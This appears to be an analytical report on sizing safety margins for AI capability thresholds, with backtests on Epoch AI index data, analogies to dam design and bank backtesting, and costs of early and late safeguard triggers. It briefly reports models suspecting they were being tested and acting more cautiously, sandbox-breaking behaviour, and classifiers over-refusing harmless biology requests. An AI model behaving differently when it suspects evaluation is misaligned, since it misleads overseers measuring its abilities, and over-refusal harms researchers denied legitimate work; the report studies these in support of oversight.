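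The developer's unreleased research is a second source. Before training a large model, the developer can list the new methods it plans to use, estimate a high but realistic gain for each from trial runs, and add those gains to ordinary growth. With 7 points of ordinary growth and two new methods worth up to 3 and 5 points, the assumed limit is 15. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's jump to research advances by its staff, so such a list might have given some warning. The sum will be too high if the methods partly duplicate each other, and too low if they reinforce each other or work better in a large model than in the trials. It also leaves out whatever the developer discovers after making the list.

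### Probable maximum rainfall

American engineers have designed for an assumed upper limit on rainfall for more than 75 years. They build dams and nuclear plants to withstand the "probable maximum precipitation", officially defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given place, area, duration and time of year. This standard applies to more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people, and to 50 nuclear power plants. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) reviews the evidence for such a limit.

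The idea goes back to Robert Horton, the leading American hydrologist of the early twentieth century, who argued on statistical and physical grounds that rainfall has an upper bound. To estimate that bound, engineers take the largest storms on record, decide where else each could have occurred, and increase the rainfall to match the most humid air possible there. They use the largest result as the maximum.

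The estimate for a given place usually comes from a single storm. For much of the eastern United States, it depends heavily on how far from Smethport, Pennsylvania, engineers believe the storm that struck there in July 1942 could have occurred. That storm dropped 780 millimetres of rain in four and a half hours, according to a measurement from a mason jar. The procedure in effect multiplies the largest observed value by a safety factor, although its name suggests a physical limit.

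Some storms have exceeded the supposed maximum. In 2017 Hurricane Harvey brought about that much rain to Texas. One analysis estimated that the highest three-day total at a long-running weather station there had a return period of about 9,000 years, which is rare but far from impossible. The National Academies called the existence of any bound "at best unsettled" and found no compelling case for one in either physics or statistics. They also objected that the list of storms was incomplete, that engineers had to decide subjectively where a storm could have moved, and that the method gave no measure of uncertainty.

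An earlier National Academies committee found many of the same flaws in 1994 but saw no compelling reason for immediate widespread changes, partly because it had no clearly better alternative. The lack of a clearly better alternative is a fair defence of an assumed limit. Engineers can apply the limit consistently, and the National Academies accept that it gave engineers a rational basis for designing dams. But people who treat the estimate as a value that nothing can exceed have no reason to ask how often it will be exceeded.

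The 2024 committee recommended a new definition, a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period. Australian engineers have attached probabilities to their maximum estimates since 1987. Under the new American definition, public agencies would choose the probability. Current estimates seem to correspond to yearly chances between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million. If every high-hazard dam had a one in 10,000 chance of failing each year, about two would fail each year. The risk would also add up across several AI developers with several dangerous thresholds each, so a chance that seems acceptable for one allowance may be too high for the industry.

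The change is still under way. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Project Updates* that the US weather agency NOAA is setting up a working group on the definition and expects to finish the first sets of new simulations by early to mid 2027. The project's timeline runs to 2030, and in late 2025 NOAA did not know whether it would have money for the work after September 2026.

AI developers are in a weaker position than these engineers. Rainfall follows known physics, so researchers can simulate thousands of years of storms and count the extreme ones. Even so, estimates of the yearly chance of exceeding the probable maximum at Whittier Narrows Dam in California differ by a factor of nearly 1,000. Nobody has a simulator for AI research, so a developer could not support a claim that its allowance had a one-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded in a given year, though the evidence could plausibly support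 a figure of 5% or 10%. Developers should also copy the reference to a climate period by stating which training methods and period an allowance covers, because new methods may bring larger gains, just as a warmer climate brings heavier extreme rain.

### Asking experts for a probability

Expert judgement can supply a probability when there are too few past gains to estimate one. Experts asked for the "largest plausible gain" will give answers that mean different things, since one may call a one-in-ten event plausible and another a one-in-a-thousand event. It is better to ask what gain they expect to be exceeded in one year out of 20. In a structured exercise, each expert answers alone with written reasons, reads the others' anonymous reasons, and then answers again. This makes the most senior person less likely to decide the result.

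The people who know most about a developer's unreleased methods work for the developer, and they have a reason to give a low figure because an early trigger would delay their own model. Outside experts have less reason to do so but also less information, so it makes sense to include both groups and to show the outsiders the planned methods in confidence. Independent experts can still forecast badly, as the METR researcher did in January 2026 with forecasts that were overly conservative.

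The developer can test its experts before relying on them. Before the next release, it could ask them to estimate, for each of 40 benchmarks, the score that the new model has a one-in-20 chance of exceeding. If the experts are well calibrated, the model should exceed about two of the 40 estimates. If it exceeds eight, that would suggest that their figures for the allowance are too low as well. But a single jump can raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so 40 results from one model are much weaker evidence than 40 results from several. The developer would have to repeat the test over several releases to learn whether its experts can anticipate jumps.

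## Testing the methods on the same record

A developer can test both its experts and the numerical methods. In a walk-forward test, it applies each method to the early part of the record and compares the result with the gain that followed. Epoch AI used this test to compare growth curves. For the ECI, it started the test in June 2024 so that each curve had at least four or five points to fit. It ranked the curves by the size of their errors, whether too high or too low. The direction matters for an allowance, which fails only if the actual gain exceeds it.

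### Four half-years

The test below uses the frontier's half-year gains from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. It starts on 1 July 2024, when the record held only two gains, 0 and 3.81 points. On that date and every six months afterwards, it calculates three allowances from the gains so far: the average, the largest, and the 95th percentile from the Student formula used earlier.

When an allowance covers the gain between assessments, the unused part measures how early the safeguards took effect. Suppose the allowance is 12 points and a model just below the trigger point gains 5 points by the next assessment. That assessment triggers the safeguards while the model is still 7 points short of the threshold. At 14 points a year, the model would take another six months to reach it.

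| Date | Next gain | Average | Largest gain | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | 12.67 | 1.9, short by 10.8 | 3.8, short by 8.9 | 22.7, early by 8.6 months |
| 1 January 2025 | 4.84 | 5.5, early by 0.6 months | 12.7, early by 6.7 months | 27.4, early by 19.3 months |
| 1 July 2025 | 7.56 | 5.3, short by 2.2 | 12.7, early by 4.4 months | 19.3, early by 10.1 months |
| 1 January 2026 | 7.41 | 5.8, short by 1.6 | 12.7, early by 4.5 months | 16.8, early by 8.0 months |
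| Misses | | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The average missed three times, but two of those misses were small. The largest observed gain missed once, when the next gain was 3.3 times the allowance. If every order of gains is equally likely, this method's chance of a miss is 1 in 3 with two past gains, then 1 in 4, 1 in 5 and 1 in 6, which adds up to 0.95 expected misses, close to the one observed.

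A miss does harm only if a threshold lies between the level the allowance covered and the level the frontier reached. Between July 2024 and July 2026, the frontier rose from 130.00 to 162.48. It would have crossed 45% of the possible thresholds in that range without safeguards in place if the allowance were the average gain, and 27% if it were the largest gain. All of the 27% would have been crossed in the second half of 2024.

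One of the fixes suggested earlier, using the higher of a long average and the average of the last two gains, would have missed twice instead of three times. It would not have prevented the first miss, because the two averages were the same in July 2024. Multiplying the largest gain by 1.5 would not have prevented that miss either. The allowance would have been 5.7 points in July 2024 and 19.0 afterwards, and the later triggers would have come 10 to 12 months early.

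### Why the percentile held

The 95th percentile has a perfect score in the table because its allowance was very large, not because the method accounted for reasoning models. With two past gains, the formula gives their mean plus about five and a half times the difference between them, which happened to be 3.81 points. A normal curve fitted to the same two gains, with no correction for the short record, would have put the 95th percentile at 6.3 points and fallen short of the actual gain by the same amount.

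Few developers would have accepted an allowance of 22.7 points at the time. The frontier had gained 3.81 points in the previous year, so the allowance equalled about six years of growth at that rate. For a threshold of 150, the trigger point would have been 127.3, which GPT-4 Turbo had already passed in April 2024, sixteen months before GPT-5 reached 150.

The result also depends on the calendar. If the half-years start on 1 April and 1 October, the first two gains are 0 and 0.32 points, so close together that the formula gives an allowance of only 1.9 points on 1 April 2024. The frontier then gained 10.13 points, exceeding the allowance by more than 8. This was the percentile's only miss in four trials on this calendar. The largest gain also missed once, and the average missed all four times. The same percentile method, applied to the same models, gave 22.7 points or 1.9 depending on when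 the half-years started. A percentile calculated from only two gains should not be trusted, whether it comes out high or low.

A forecast range around a trend line fails in a similar way when the trend breaks. Epoch AI drew a 90% prediction band around its line for non-reasoning models, allowing for errors in the scores and for scatter around the line. On the day OpenAI released o1, the top of that band (its 95th percentile) was about 139.2, and o1 scored 142.67. Epoch AI had fitted the line to models released as late as February 2025, so the band used data that no forecaster had in July 2024.

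### A provisional fifth trial

On 1 July 2026, with all six gains in the record, the average gave an allowance of 6.05 points, the largest gain 12.67 and the percentile 15.3. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives its ECI as 173.4, which is 10.9 points above the July frontier. The average would again have been too small, by 4.9 points, while the largest gain would have covered the increase with 1.7 points to spare and the percentile with 4.4.

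These numbers are less reliable than those in the table. Epoch AI moved the index to its Bayesian method on 4 November, so part of the difference between 162.48 and 173.4 could come from the change of method. An allowance based on average growth would cover the difference only if the change accounted for almost 5 points of it. An allowance based on the largest gain does cover it, but an error of less than 2 points could reverse that result, and so could a stronger model released before 1 January 2027.

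The September trend line did reasonably well here. In mid-November the top of Epoch AI's band for reasoning models was about 174, just above Fable 5.2. The same band reaches 176.4 on 1 January 2027. A developer that used it on 1 July 2026 as a percentile forecast would have set an allowance of 13.9 points, close to the 15.3 from the six gains. (Epoch AI fitted the band in September, but no model released after June affected the line.)

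### How much the test can show

With only four trials, we can detect a very bad method but can hardly confirm a good one. An allowance that covered 95% of gains would have an 81% chance of no misses in four half-years. That chance would be 41% for an allowance that covered 80% of gains and 6% for one that covered half. The average's three misses are also weak evidence. If gains exceeded the average exactly half the time, it would still have a 31% chance of missing at least three times in four.

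The test also uses scores that nobody had on the dates in the table. The ECI's units depend on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and old scores can shift as new results arrive, according to Epoch AI's FAQ. A developer working in July 2024 would have had a different scale, fewer benchmarks and probably noisier gains. Errors in the scores could explain the average's last two misses, of 2.2 and 1.6 points, but the 2024 misses on this calendar are far too large for that.

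The methods can perform differently on a single developer's record than on the frontier's. On OpenAI's half-year gains, the counts match the frontier's, with three misses for the average, one for the largest gain and none for the percentile. Anthropic's record starts later and allows only three trials, beginning in January 2025. The average misses two of them and the largest gain misses one. The percentile misses none, but its January 2026 allowance is 12.9 points and Anthropic's next gain was 12.5. That 0.4-point margin is well within the measurement error, so the percentile could just as well have failed.

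The table has no column for an extreme-value model because the record had too few large gains to fit one. With the cut-off of 5 points used earlier, it contained none by the first date, one by the second and third, and two by the last. The analyst would have had to assume the shape of the tail, and anyone who chooses it today knows about the 12.67-point gain, so the test would reflect hindsight. Limits based on compute and planned methods have the same problem unless a developer wrote them down at the time.

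### Revising after a miss

One miss does not prove that the method is wrong, since even a 95% allowance should fail occasionally. Bank supervisors face the same problem when they check banks' risk models, and they have used formal tests since the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). In the version in the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Backtesting* rule, a bank counts the days among the last 250 on which it lost more than its model's 99% limit. An accurate model should average 2.5 such days. The count puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines the scaling factor for its risk measure.

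The Basel Committee chose a middle (amber) zone over a single cut-off because some counts fit an accurate model and an inaccurate one equally well, according to *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from the Saudi central bank (SAMA). The current international rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), treat a red result as almost certain evidence of a faulty model and an amber one as a reason for questions.

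A developer that tests every six months would need 125 years to collect 250 trials, but it can still use zones with far fewer. If an allowance really covers 95% of gains, the chance of exactly one miss in four half-years is 17%, and the chance of two or more is 1.4%. One miss would therefore be amber, and two or more would be red. The developer should also consider the size of the miss, which isn't part of the banks' count. A gain 3.3 times the allowance is a reason to change the method even if it happens only once.

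#### Checking the measurement

After a miss, the developer should first check whether the gain was real, keeping the stronger safeguards on in the meantime. It can rerun the old and new models under the same conditions and recalculate both scores from one edition of the index. Test conditions can change scores substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard test software and 97.7% with software tailored to the provider, according to thezvi. Comparing one model's standard score with another's tailored score would create a false jump.

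The developer should also look for signs of training aimed at the benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that such training can lead it to overestimate some models, and that companies may publish only their best results. To counter selective publication, it runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. If the gain shrinks sharply on private tests that the developer did not train for, the allowance may have been adequate after all.

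Errors can also hide growth. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 suspected traps and fake counterparties in a simulated vending business run by Andon Labs. It also took far less financial risk, which Andon Labs thought partly explained its poor performance. Checking only for reasons to lower the new score would miss any growth that such suspicion hides.

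#### A step or a faster trend

If the check confirms the gain, the developer has to ask whether it was a single step or the start of faster growth. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with earlier ones and found that the 2024 jump was both. Ho and colleagues note that their statistical method for detecting faster growth tests for one sudden break, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

Suppose that after the second half of 2024 a developer compared two explanations for that half-year's jump. Later half-years should bring gains of about 3 points each, as before, if the jump was a single step, or about 7 if growth had sped up. The next gain was 4.84 points, almost halfway between the two, so it barely helped to distinguish them. The one after that was 7.56. If gains scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier invented example, the two results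 together favour faster growth by about 11 to 1. The developer would have had to wait for this evidence until January 2026, a year after the miss, and longer if they had not known in advance that the faster rate was 7.

During that year the allowance should stay at least as large as the gain that caused the miss. The average alone would not keep it that high, because the 12.67-point gain raised the average only from 1.9 to 5.5 points. A developer can set the condition for lowering the allowance in advance, for example two consecutive half-years near the old rate. The developer should count only models comparable to the one that jumped. Claude Opus 4.7 came just after Claude Mythos Preview and landed close to Anthropic's old trend line, but it was the weaker model, so it was poor evidence about the next model of Mythos Preview's class.

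#### Recording the reason

The developer should record the old allowance, the gain that exceeded it, the data behind both, the suspected cause and the evidence that would justify lowering the allowance again. A later reviewer can then check whether the reason held up. The reviewer can test a reason like "We have adopted a new training method" against the next two or three models, but can't test "exceptional circumstances" because it would fit any miss.

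If an early trigger leads to a smaller allowance, the record should also show how that allowance would have performed in every earlier half-year.

### Signs that an allowance was chosen to avoid a trigger

A developer has many reasonable choices in sizing the allowance, and it usually knows its newest model's score when it makes them. A reviewer can use that score to work out which allowances would trigger the safeguards. With a threshold of 170 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.48, any allowance below 7.52 points leaves the safeguards off. The average of all six gains (6.05 points) and half a year's growth at 14 points a year (7 points) are both below that limit. The average of the last four gains (8.12 points), the largest gain and the 95th percentile would all trigger the safeguards. The second-largest gain (7.56 points) would also trigger them, by 0.04 points. If the developer's figure is one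 of the few just under the limit, the reviewer should ask when and why the developer chose it.

The timing of a change in method is often more informative than its size. A developer that switches from a percentile to an average after seeing a score but before publishing a decision has a conflict of interest, even if the average is defensible. Smaller changes can also lower the allowance. With the six frontier gains, moving from the 95th percentile to the 90th lowers it from 15.3 points to 12.9, and the 80th percentile gives 10.3. Starting the half-years in April also lowers the largest gain. Each change looks technical, and a developer could give a plausible reason for it.

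The reviewer should also compare how the developer treats large and small gains. A developer that leaves out the second half of 2024 because reasoning models were a special case would be more convincing if it also left out the first half-year, when no new model beat GPT-4. Another warning sign is a developer that lowers the allowance soon after an early trigger but waits for more data before changing it after a miss.

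Developers can avoid a trigger without changing the allowance. Because they mostly define thresholds in words, they can move a threshold from 170 to 174 on the index without changing its description, which has the same effect as cutting the allowance by 4 points. They can also calculate the allowance for a three-month interval and then run the next assessment after five months. A reviewer who sees only the allowance won't notice either change, so the developer should also publish the threshold's position on the index and the actual assessment dates.

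None of this proves bad faith. A new edition of the index can lower past gains for legitimate reasons, and a developer may discover a real mistake just as a model approaches the trigger point. The developer can protect itself by giving an outside reviewer its rules before testing. If it later needs to change a rule, it can report the result under both the old and new rules, and apply the stricter result until the reviewer has examined the change.

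## Weighing early triggers against late ones

On the frontier's record, an allowance set at the 95th percentile avoided every miss but triggered safeguards 8 to 19 months early, while one set at the average missed three times out of four. To choose between them, a developer needs to know how bad an early trigger is compared with a miss. A rule from inventory theory converts that comparison into a percentile.

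### The cost-ratio rule

A developer has to set the allowance before knowing how large the next capability gain will be, much as a newsvendor has to order newspapers in the morning before knowing how many people will want one. The newsvendor loses money on each unsold paper and loses a sale each time a customer leaves without a paper. *The Newsvendor Problem* traces this model to Edgeworth in 1888 and its formal version to Arrow, Harris and Marschak in 1951.

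Let each point of unused margin cost e and each point of shortfall cost l, and let F be the chance that the allowance covers the next gain. If the developer raises the allowance very slightly, the extra margin goes unused with probability F and reduces a shortfall with probability 1 − F. Per point, the increase costs e × F and saves l × (1 − F). The developer should keep raising the allowance until the two are equal:

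e × F = l × (1 − F), which gives F = l/(l + e).

If a point of shortfall is as bad as a point of unused margin, F is 50% and the best allowance is the median gain. If it is 19 times as bad, F is 95%, and if it is 99 times as bad, F is 99%. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, each point of unused margin means running the safeguards for about 26 days before anyone needs them.

A reviewer can also use the rule to infer the ratio from a developer's allowance. An allowance set at average growth covers roughly half of all gains, so a developer that uses it implicitly treats a point of shortfall as no worse than 26 days of unnecessary safeguards. The largest of six gains has a 6 in 7 chance of covering the next one, so using it implies a ratio of 6 to 1 between the same two harms. The developer may not have weighed the two harms when it picked its method, but a reviewer can still ask whether it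 would defend the implied ratio.

A developer with a short list of gains should take the smallest value whose cumulative share reaches F, as Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Capacity Planning for Short Life Cycle Products* explains. For the frontier's six half-year gains, that value is 4.84 points if a shortfall is as bad as unused margin, and 12.67 points if it is more than 5 times as bad. A developer who thinks a shortfall is 6 times as bad therefore gets the same allowance as one who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad. To get different allowances for these two cases, the developer has to assume a distribution. The Student formula used earlier gives 15.3 points if a shortfall is 19 times as bad and 21.6 points if it is 99 times as bad.

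The rule in this form treats every model as if it started the interval just below the trigger point. Most models start lower and use up part of their gain reaching it. If the starting distance is arbitrary, F should equal the average of the part of each gain that fits within the allowance, divided by the average gain. For the six frontier gains at 19 to 1, this correction lowers the allowance from 12.67 to 10.9 points. With a fat tail, it raises the allowance instead, because a very large gain is more likely than a small one to carry a model past the trigger point. For the power law used earlier, scaled to a mean of 6 points, the allowance rises from 13.4 to 30 points.

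### How the shape of the harm changes the answer

The rule assumes that harm rises in proportion to the shortfall. Some harms don't. The theft of a model's weights may do most of its damage whether the model is 1 point past the threshold or 10. With a fixed loss L for any miss, an extra point of margin saves L times the chance that the gain lands within that point. The developer should stop where

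e × F = L × f,

with f standing for the probability density of gains at the allowance. A percentile alone no longer settles the matter, because the answer depends on how many gains lie just beyond the allowance.

Harm can also grow faster than the shortfall. A model slightly past a cyber threshold might help with a few more attacks, while one far past it might run whole campaigns. The next table compares three ways harm could depend on the shortfall, with harm measured in units of e. In the first, harm is 19 times the shortfall in points. In the second, any miss causes 114 units of harm, which is 19 times an average shortfall of 6 points. In the third, harm is 19 times the square of the shortfall, so a 10-point shortfall is 100 times as bad as a 1-point one. All three distributions have a mean gain of 6 points, and the normal one has a standard deviation of 4.

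| Distribution of gains | Harm per point | Fixed loss | Harm grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.6 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| Exponential | 18.0 | 18.0 | 32.6 |
| Power law | 13.4 | 12.9 | 342 |

A fixed loss makes an enormous overshoot no worse than a tiny one, so the fat tail has little influence on the allowance. With squared harm it takes over completely. An allowance of 342 points is about twice the highest ECI score so far, so every model would need the safeguards. (Strictly, the expected harm under this power law is infinite at any allowance. At 342 points, one more point of margin would cost as much as it saves.)

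This table doesn't justify an allowance of 342 points, because real harm has a ceiling, and a harm curve that flattens out gives a smaller allowance. But a developer that relies on expected harm has to say where it thinks harm stops growing, and that judgement can matter more than the choice between the 95th and the 99th percentile.

### What early triggers have cost

The best-documented precautionary activation is Anthropic's, from May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company prepared stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for its next top model before it knew whether the model would need them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been far enough below the weapons threshold not to need them. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready in time and wanted practice in running them. When it released Claude Opus 4, it had still not determined whether they were necessary, and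 it said it might return to the earlier safeguards if they weren't.

#### Computing power and wrongly refused requests

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of harmful ones. The first research version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic's summary of that research, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that the added computing costs and refusals had limited the system's viability for deployment.

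Those figures are probably too high for the classifiers Anthropic switched on in May 2025. In its activation report, the company said it had significantly reduced false positives since the research phase and expected only "moderate" extra computing, but it gave no percentage for either.

Later versions needed much less computing. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a check that uses little computing screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The first check reuses calculations that the model already makes while writing an answer. Because it passes exchanges on instead of refusing them, it can raise many false alarms without bothering users. Anthropic put the extra computing at roughly 1% and the refusal rate for harmless requests at 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the first version.

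Better training data also helped. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, found that including training examples generated from a list of harmless topics improved robustness by over 40%. In preliminary tests, adding topics that an earlier classifier had wrongly blocked also reduced false positives.

Under the cost-ratio rule, less burdensome safeguards justify a larger allowance. If wrongly refused requests were the only harm from an early trigger, the fall in their rate from 0.38% to 0.05% would turn a ratio of 19 to 1 into about 144 to 1. The allowance would move from the 95th percentile to the 99.3rd, or from 15.3 points to about 23 with the Student formula. An early trigger may also have a benefit, since a developer that runs safeguards before it needs them has more time to make them less burdensome.

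#### Researchers who need the blocked abilities

A refusal rate averaged over all users is a poor measure of the effect on the people most affected. If biologists sent one request in 1,000 and received all the wrong refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the classifiers blocked half of their requests.

Outside measurements suggest that refusals can be very concentrated. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well AI models screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with all of them. The paper doesn't establish how much of this came from Anthropic's early safeguards, and one screening task is a poor guide to biology in general. But the refusals hindered work meant to make biology safer.

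Security researchers face a similar problem. Claude Fable 5 passes their requests to a weaker model, as it does with biology and chemistry requests, and only vetted partners can use the less restricted Mythos 5. This keeps Mythos 5's ability to write exploits from attackers, but also from defenders who aren't partners. Those defenders' losses belong in e, and they may be large if attackers have another powerful model.

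These restrictions may not have been early. Anthropic treated the underlying model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

Exemptions reduce the burden on researchers. Under ASL-3, organisations that pass checks on their legitimacy, security and past compliance can have some classifiers turned off. This helps established laboratories more than students, independent researchers or anyone whose application is still pending.

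#### OpenAI's treatment of biology and cyber

OpenAI also applies safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) treats that model as "High" in biology and chemistry, so the safeguards used for GPT-5 apply. The model's test results were mixed. It scored 77% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, close to the experts' 80%, and beat the median expert on virology problems, but it did worse than the median expert on a test of correcting published laboratory protocols.

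In cyber, OpenAI judged the model below High but expected later models to reach that level in the near future. It was already expanding its monitoring and enforcement and working on ways to help defenders. The system card gives no figures for what these precautions cost. OpenAI also said that excellent results on all three of its cyber tests would be necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests leave out features of real networks such as active defences and clutter.

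#### Staff time and delay

The security part of ASL-3 involved more than 100 new controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related jobs, at the low end of the 5% to 10% the standard anticipated. Many of them would have worked on security anyway, so the percentage doesn't measure what the early trigger added.

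Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes further drawbacks in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Staff across the company had to build the classifiers into its products, keep them cheap, answer complaints about false positives, decide on exemptions and coordinate with partners that sell the models. He is unsure whether the resulting protection was worth the effort. He also worries that the focus on protecting weights led the company to neglect ordinary security improvements that would have helped against many threats.

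The longest delays arise when a trigger fires before the safeguards exist. If the safeguards take nine months to build and the trigger fires six months before the model reaches the threshold, the developer must hold the model back for three months or run it without them. Anthropic largely avoided this in 2025 by starting work on its safeguards early. A wider allowance makes the trigger fire sooner, which reduces the delay if the trigger starts preparation rather than immediately restricting the model.

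### Thresholds that fire without visible danger

If safeguards are repeatedly activated and no danger appears, staff, customers and governments may stop taking the thresholds seriously. The closest thing to a test of this is Anthropic's decision to replace its policy in February 2026, nine months after the activation.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change: capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, politics had moved against regulation, and the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Only the first reason directly concerns early triggers. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial didn't settle the matter either, partly because stronger models were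 available by the time such studies finished.

Anthropic responded to that uncertainty by adding safeguards, but conceded that its doubts made "a weak external case" for asking other companies to act. Karnofsky writes that nine months after the activation, the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk, and that slowing down unilaterally on such evidence would probably look like crying wolf. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* could not tell how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had.

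This is weak evidence that early triggers destroy belief in thresholds. Karnofsky was defending a change he had pushed for, and his remark about crying wolf is a prediction about a slowdown that never happened. GovAI does report a loss of trust, but it came from Anthropic dropping what people had understood as a firm promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A developer can lose credibility by weakening a commitment as well as by triggering one early.

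Anthropic's account of the costs supports early triggers, at least for safeguards of this kind. The company wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It also kept those protections when it rewrote its policy and could have dropped them, which suggests that it did not consider the activation a waste.

A wide allowance offers little protection, however, if the people who apply it have a strong reason to keep the score below the trigger point, as they may when the trigger has severe consequences. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached the next level could have forced Anthropic to pause development. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. GovAI lists the same incentive among Anthropic's arguments for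 changing the policy. The February decision is therefore better evidence against attaching a pause to an ambiguous test than against acting early.

### What late triggers can cost

A developer can usually undo an early trigger, but it cannot undo a theft of weights or recall weights it has published. Thieves can run the stolen model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it, and ask it for help as often as they like. Repeated help matters because, according to the experts Anthropic consulted, most of the ways a model could contribute to such weapons involve long processes and many interactions.

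*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to express such losses as expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. They also multiply by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's servers and lower for one with restricted access. The factor may be higher for a model with published weights, because anyone can copy the weights and remove the safety training.

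Anterola and colleagues start with a figure for cybercrime of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, so the choice of baseline alone can change the result thirtyfold. They describe their inputs as illustrative assumptions, and for biology they found too little evidence to support any number. The harm from a late trigger is therefore least certain in biology, where the possible harm is often thought to be worst.

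An example with invented figures shows how much these estimates matter. A developer spends $10 billion a year running its models, and each point of shortfall raises global cybercrime by 0.1% for one year. On the $500 billion baseline, a point of shortfall costs $500 million. A point of unused margin costs about $7 million if the safeguards add 1% to computing costs, and about $169 million if they add 23.7%. The last two columns give the best allowance under the Student formula for the frontier's six gains.

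| Harm that the developer counts | Cost ratio, 1% overhead | Cost ratio, 23.7% overhead | Allowance, 1% overhead | Allowance, 23.7% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 70 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 20 points | 9.4 points |
| One-tenth of it | 7 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 12 points | 2.3 points |

The second row is there because a developer whose model helps an attacker bears only part of the victims' losses, perhaps through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. In this example, the developer would therefore choose a much smaller allowance than the public would want. Competition adds to the problem because a developer that triggers early takes on a burden that its rivals can avoid.

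Early triggers also harm people other than developers. The example leaves out wrongly refused requests, delayed research and lost defensive use, and much of this harm falls on users. Including these losses would lower the cost ratio. All of these losses are estimates, and most of the important ones have no market price. It would be reasonable for a developer to publish the ratio it used and for someone without a stake in the release to review it.

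Legislators have put rough numbers on harms they consider catastrophic. As Anterola and colleagues note, laws in California and New York refer to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Those figures define a category of risk, but a developer would also need to know how likely a miss is to cause such an event before putting that harm into the rule.

### Staged triggers

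A developer needs a single allowance for all safeguards only if they all take effect at the same time. Some safeguards are much more burdensome than others, so the developer can set an allowance for each one separately. Safeguards that are easy to adopt and reverse get a larger allowance than burdensome ones.

Testing already works in somewhat similar stages. The Frontier Model Forum describes low-effort comparisons with earlier models, then tests of particular skills that experts consider bottlenecks, such as laboratory work, and finally simulations of large parts of an attack. If a model can remove a bottleneck, a developer may add precautionary safeguards or move on to the more resource-intensive tests. OpenAI also acted in stages in cyber, where it prepared before any model reached the High level.

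The next table applies the idea to a threshold of 170 on the ECI. The cost ratios are invented, and the allowances come from the Student formula for the six frontier gains. The last column gives the first half-yearly assessment at which the frontier would have triggered each step.

| Step | Cost ratio | Allowance | Trigger point | Set off on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent tests, security preparation | 99 to 1 | 21.6 | 148.4 | 1 January 2026 |
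| Classifiers, with exemptions for vetted users | 19 to 1 | 15.3 | 154.7 | 1 January 2026 |
| Full abilities for vetted partners only | 3 to 1 | 9.4 | 160.6 | 1 July 2026 |

All three steps would have been in place by the time Claude Fable 5.2 passed 170 in November 2026. A single trigger set at 163, based on average growth, would have failed because Claude Fable 5 was just below that level in July.

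If a point of shortfall does the same harm at every step, the three ratios imply that the steps' monthly costs are in the proportion 1 to 5 to 33. By mid-November, the staged plan would have cost about half as much as switching everything on at the 95th percentile. A single trigger at the largest past gain, 12.67 points, would have cost slightly less than the staged plan because it would have fired on 1 July. But the developer would have started its security preparations six months later, leaving only four and a half months to finish them.

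The allowances in the table use gains that nobody knew in January. Recalculating them at each date from the gains known by then doesn't change when the second and third steps turn on, but the first step would have been on since July 2024, because a 99th percentile calculated from two gains is very large.

#### Where staging fails

The plan would have done worse with a threshold of 140. On 1 July 2024 the frontier stood at 130.00, just below the 130.6 that would have triggered the last and most burdensome step. By the next assessment, o1 had reached 142.67. The tests, security work and classifiers would have been running, but the public would still have had access to the model's full abilities. A jump can exceed a narrow margin whatever steps come before it, so the plan depends on how well those steps limit harm until the last one takes effect.

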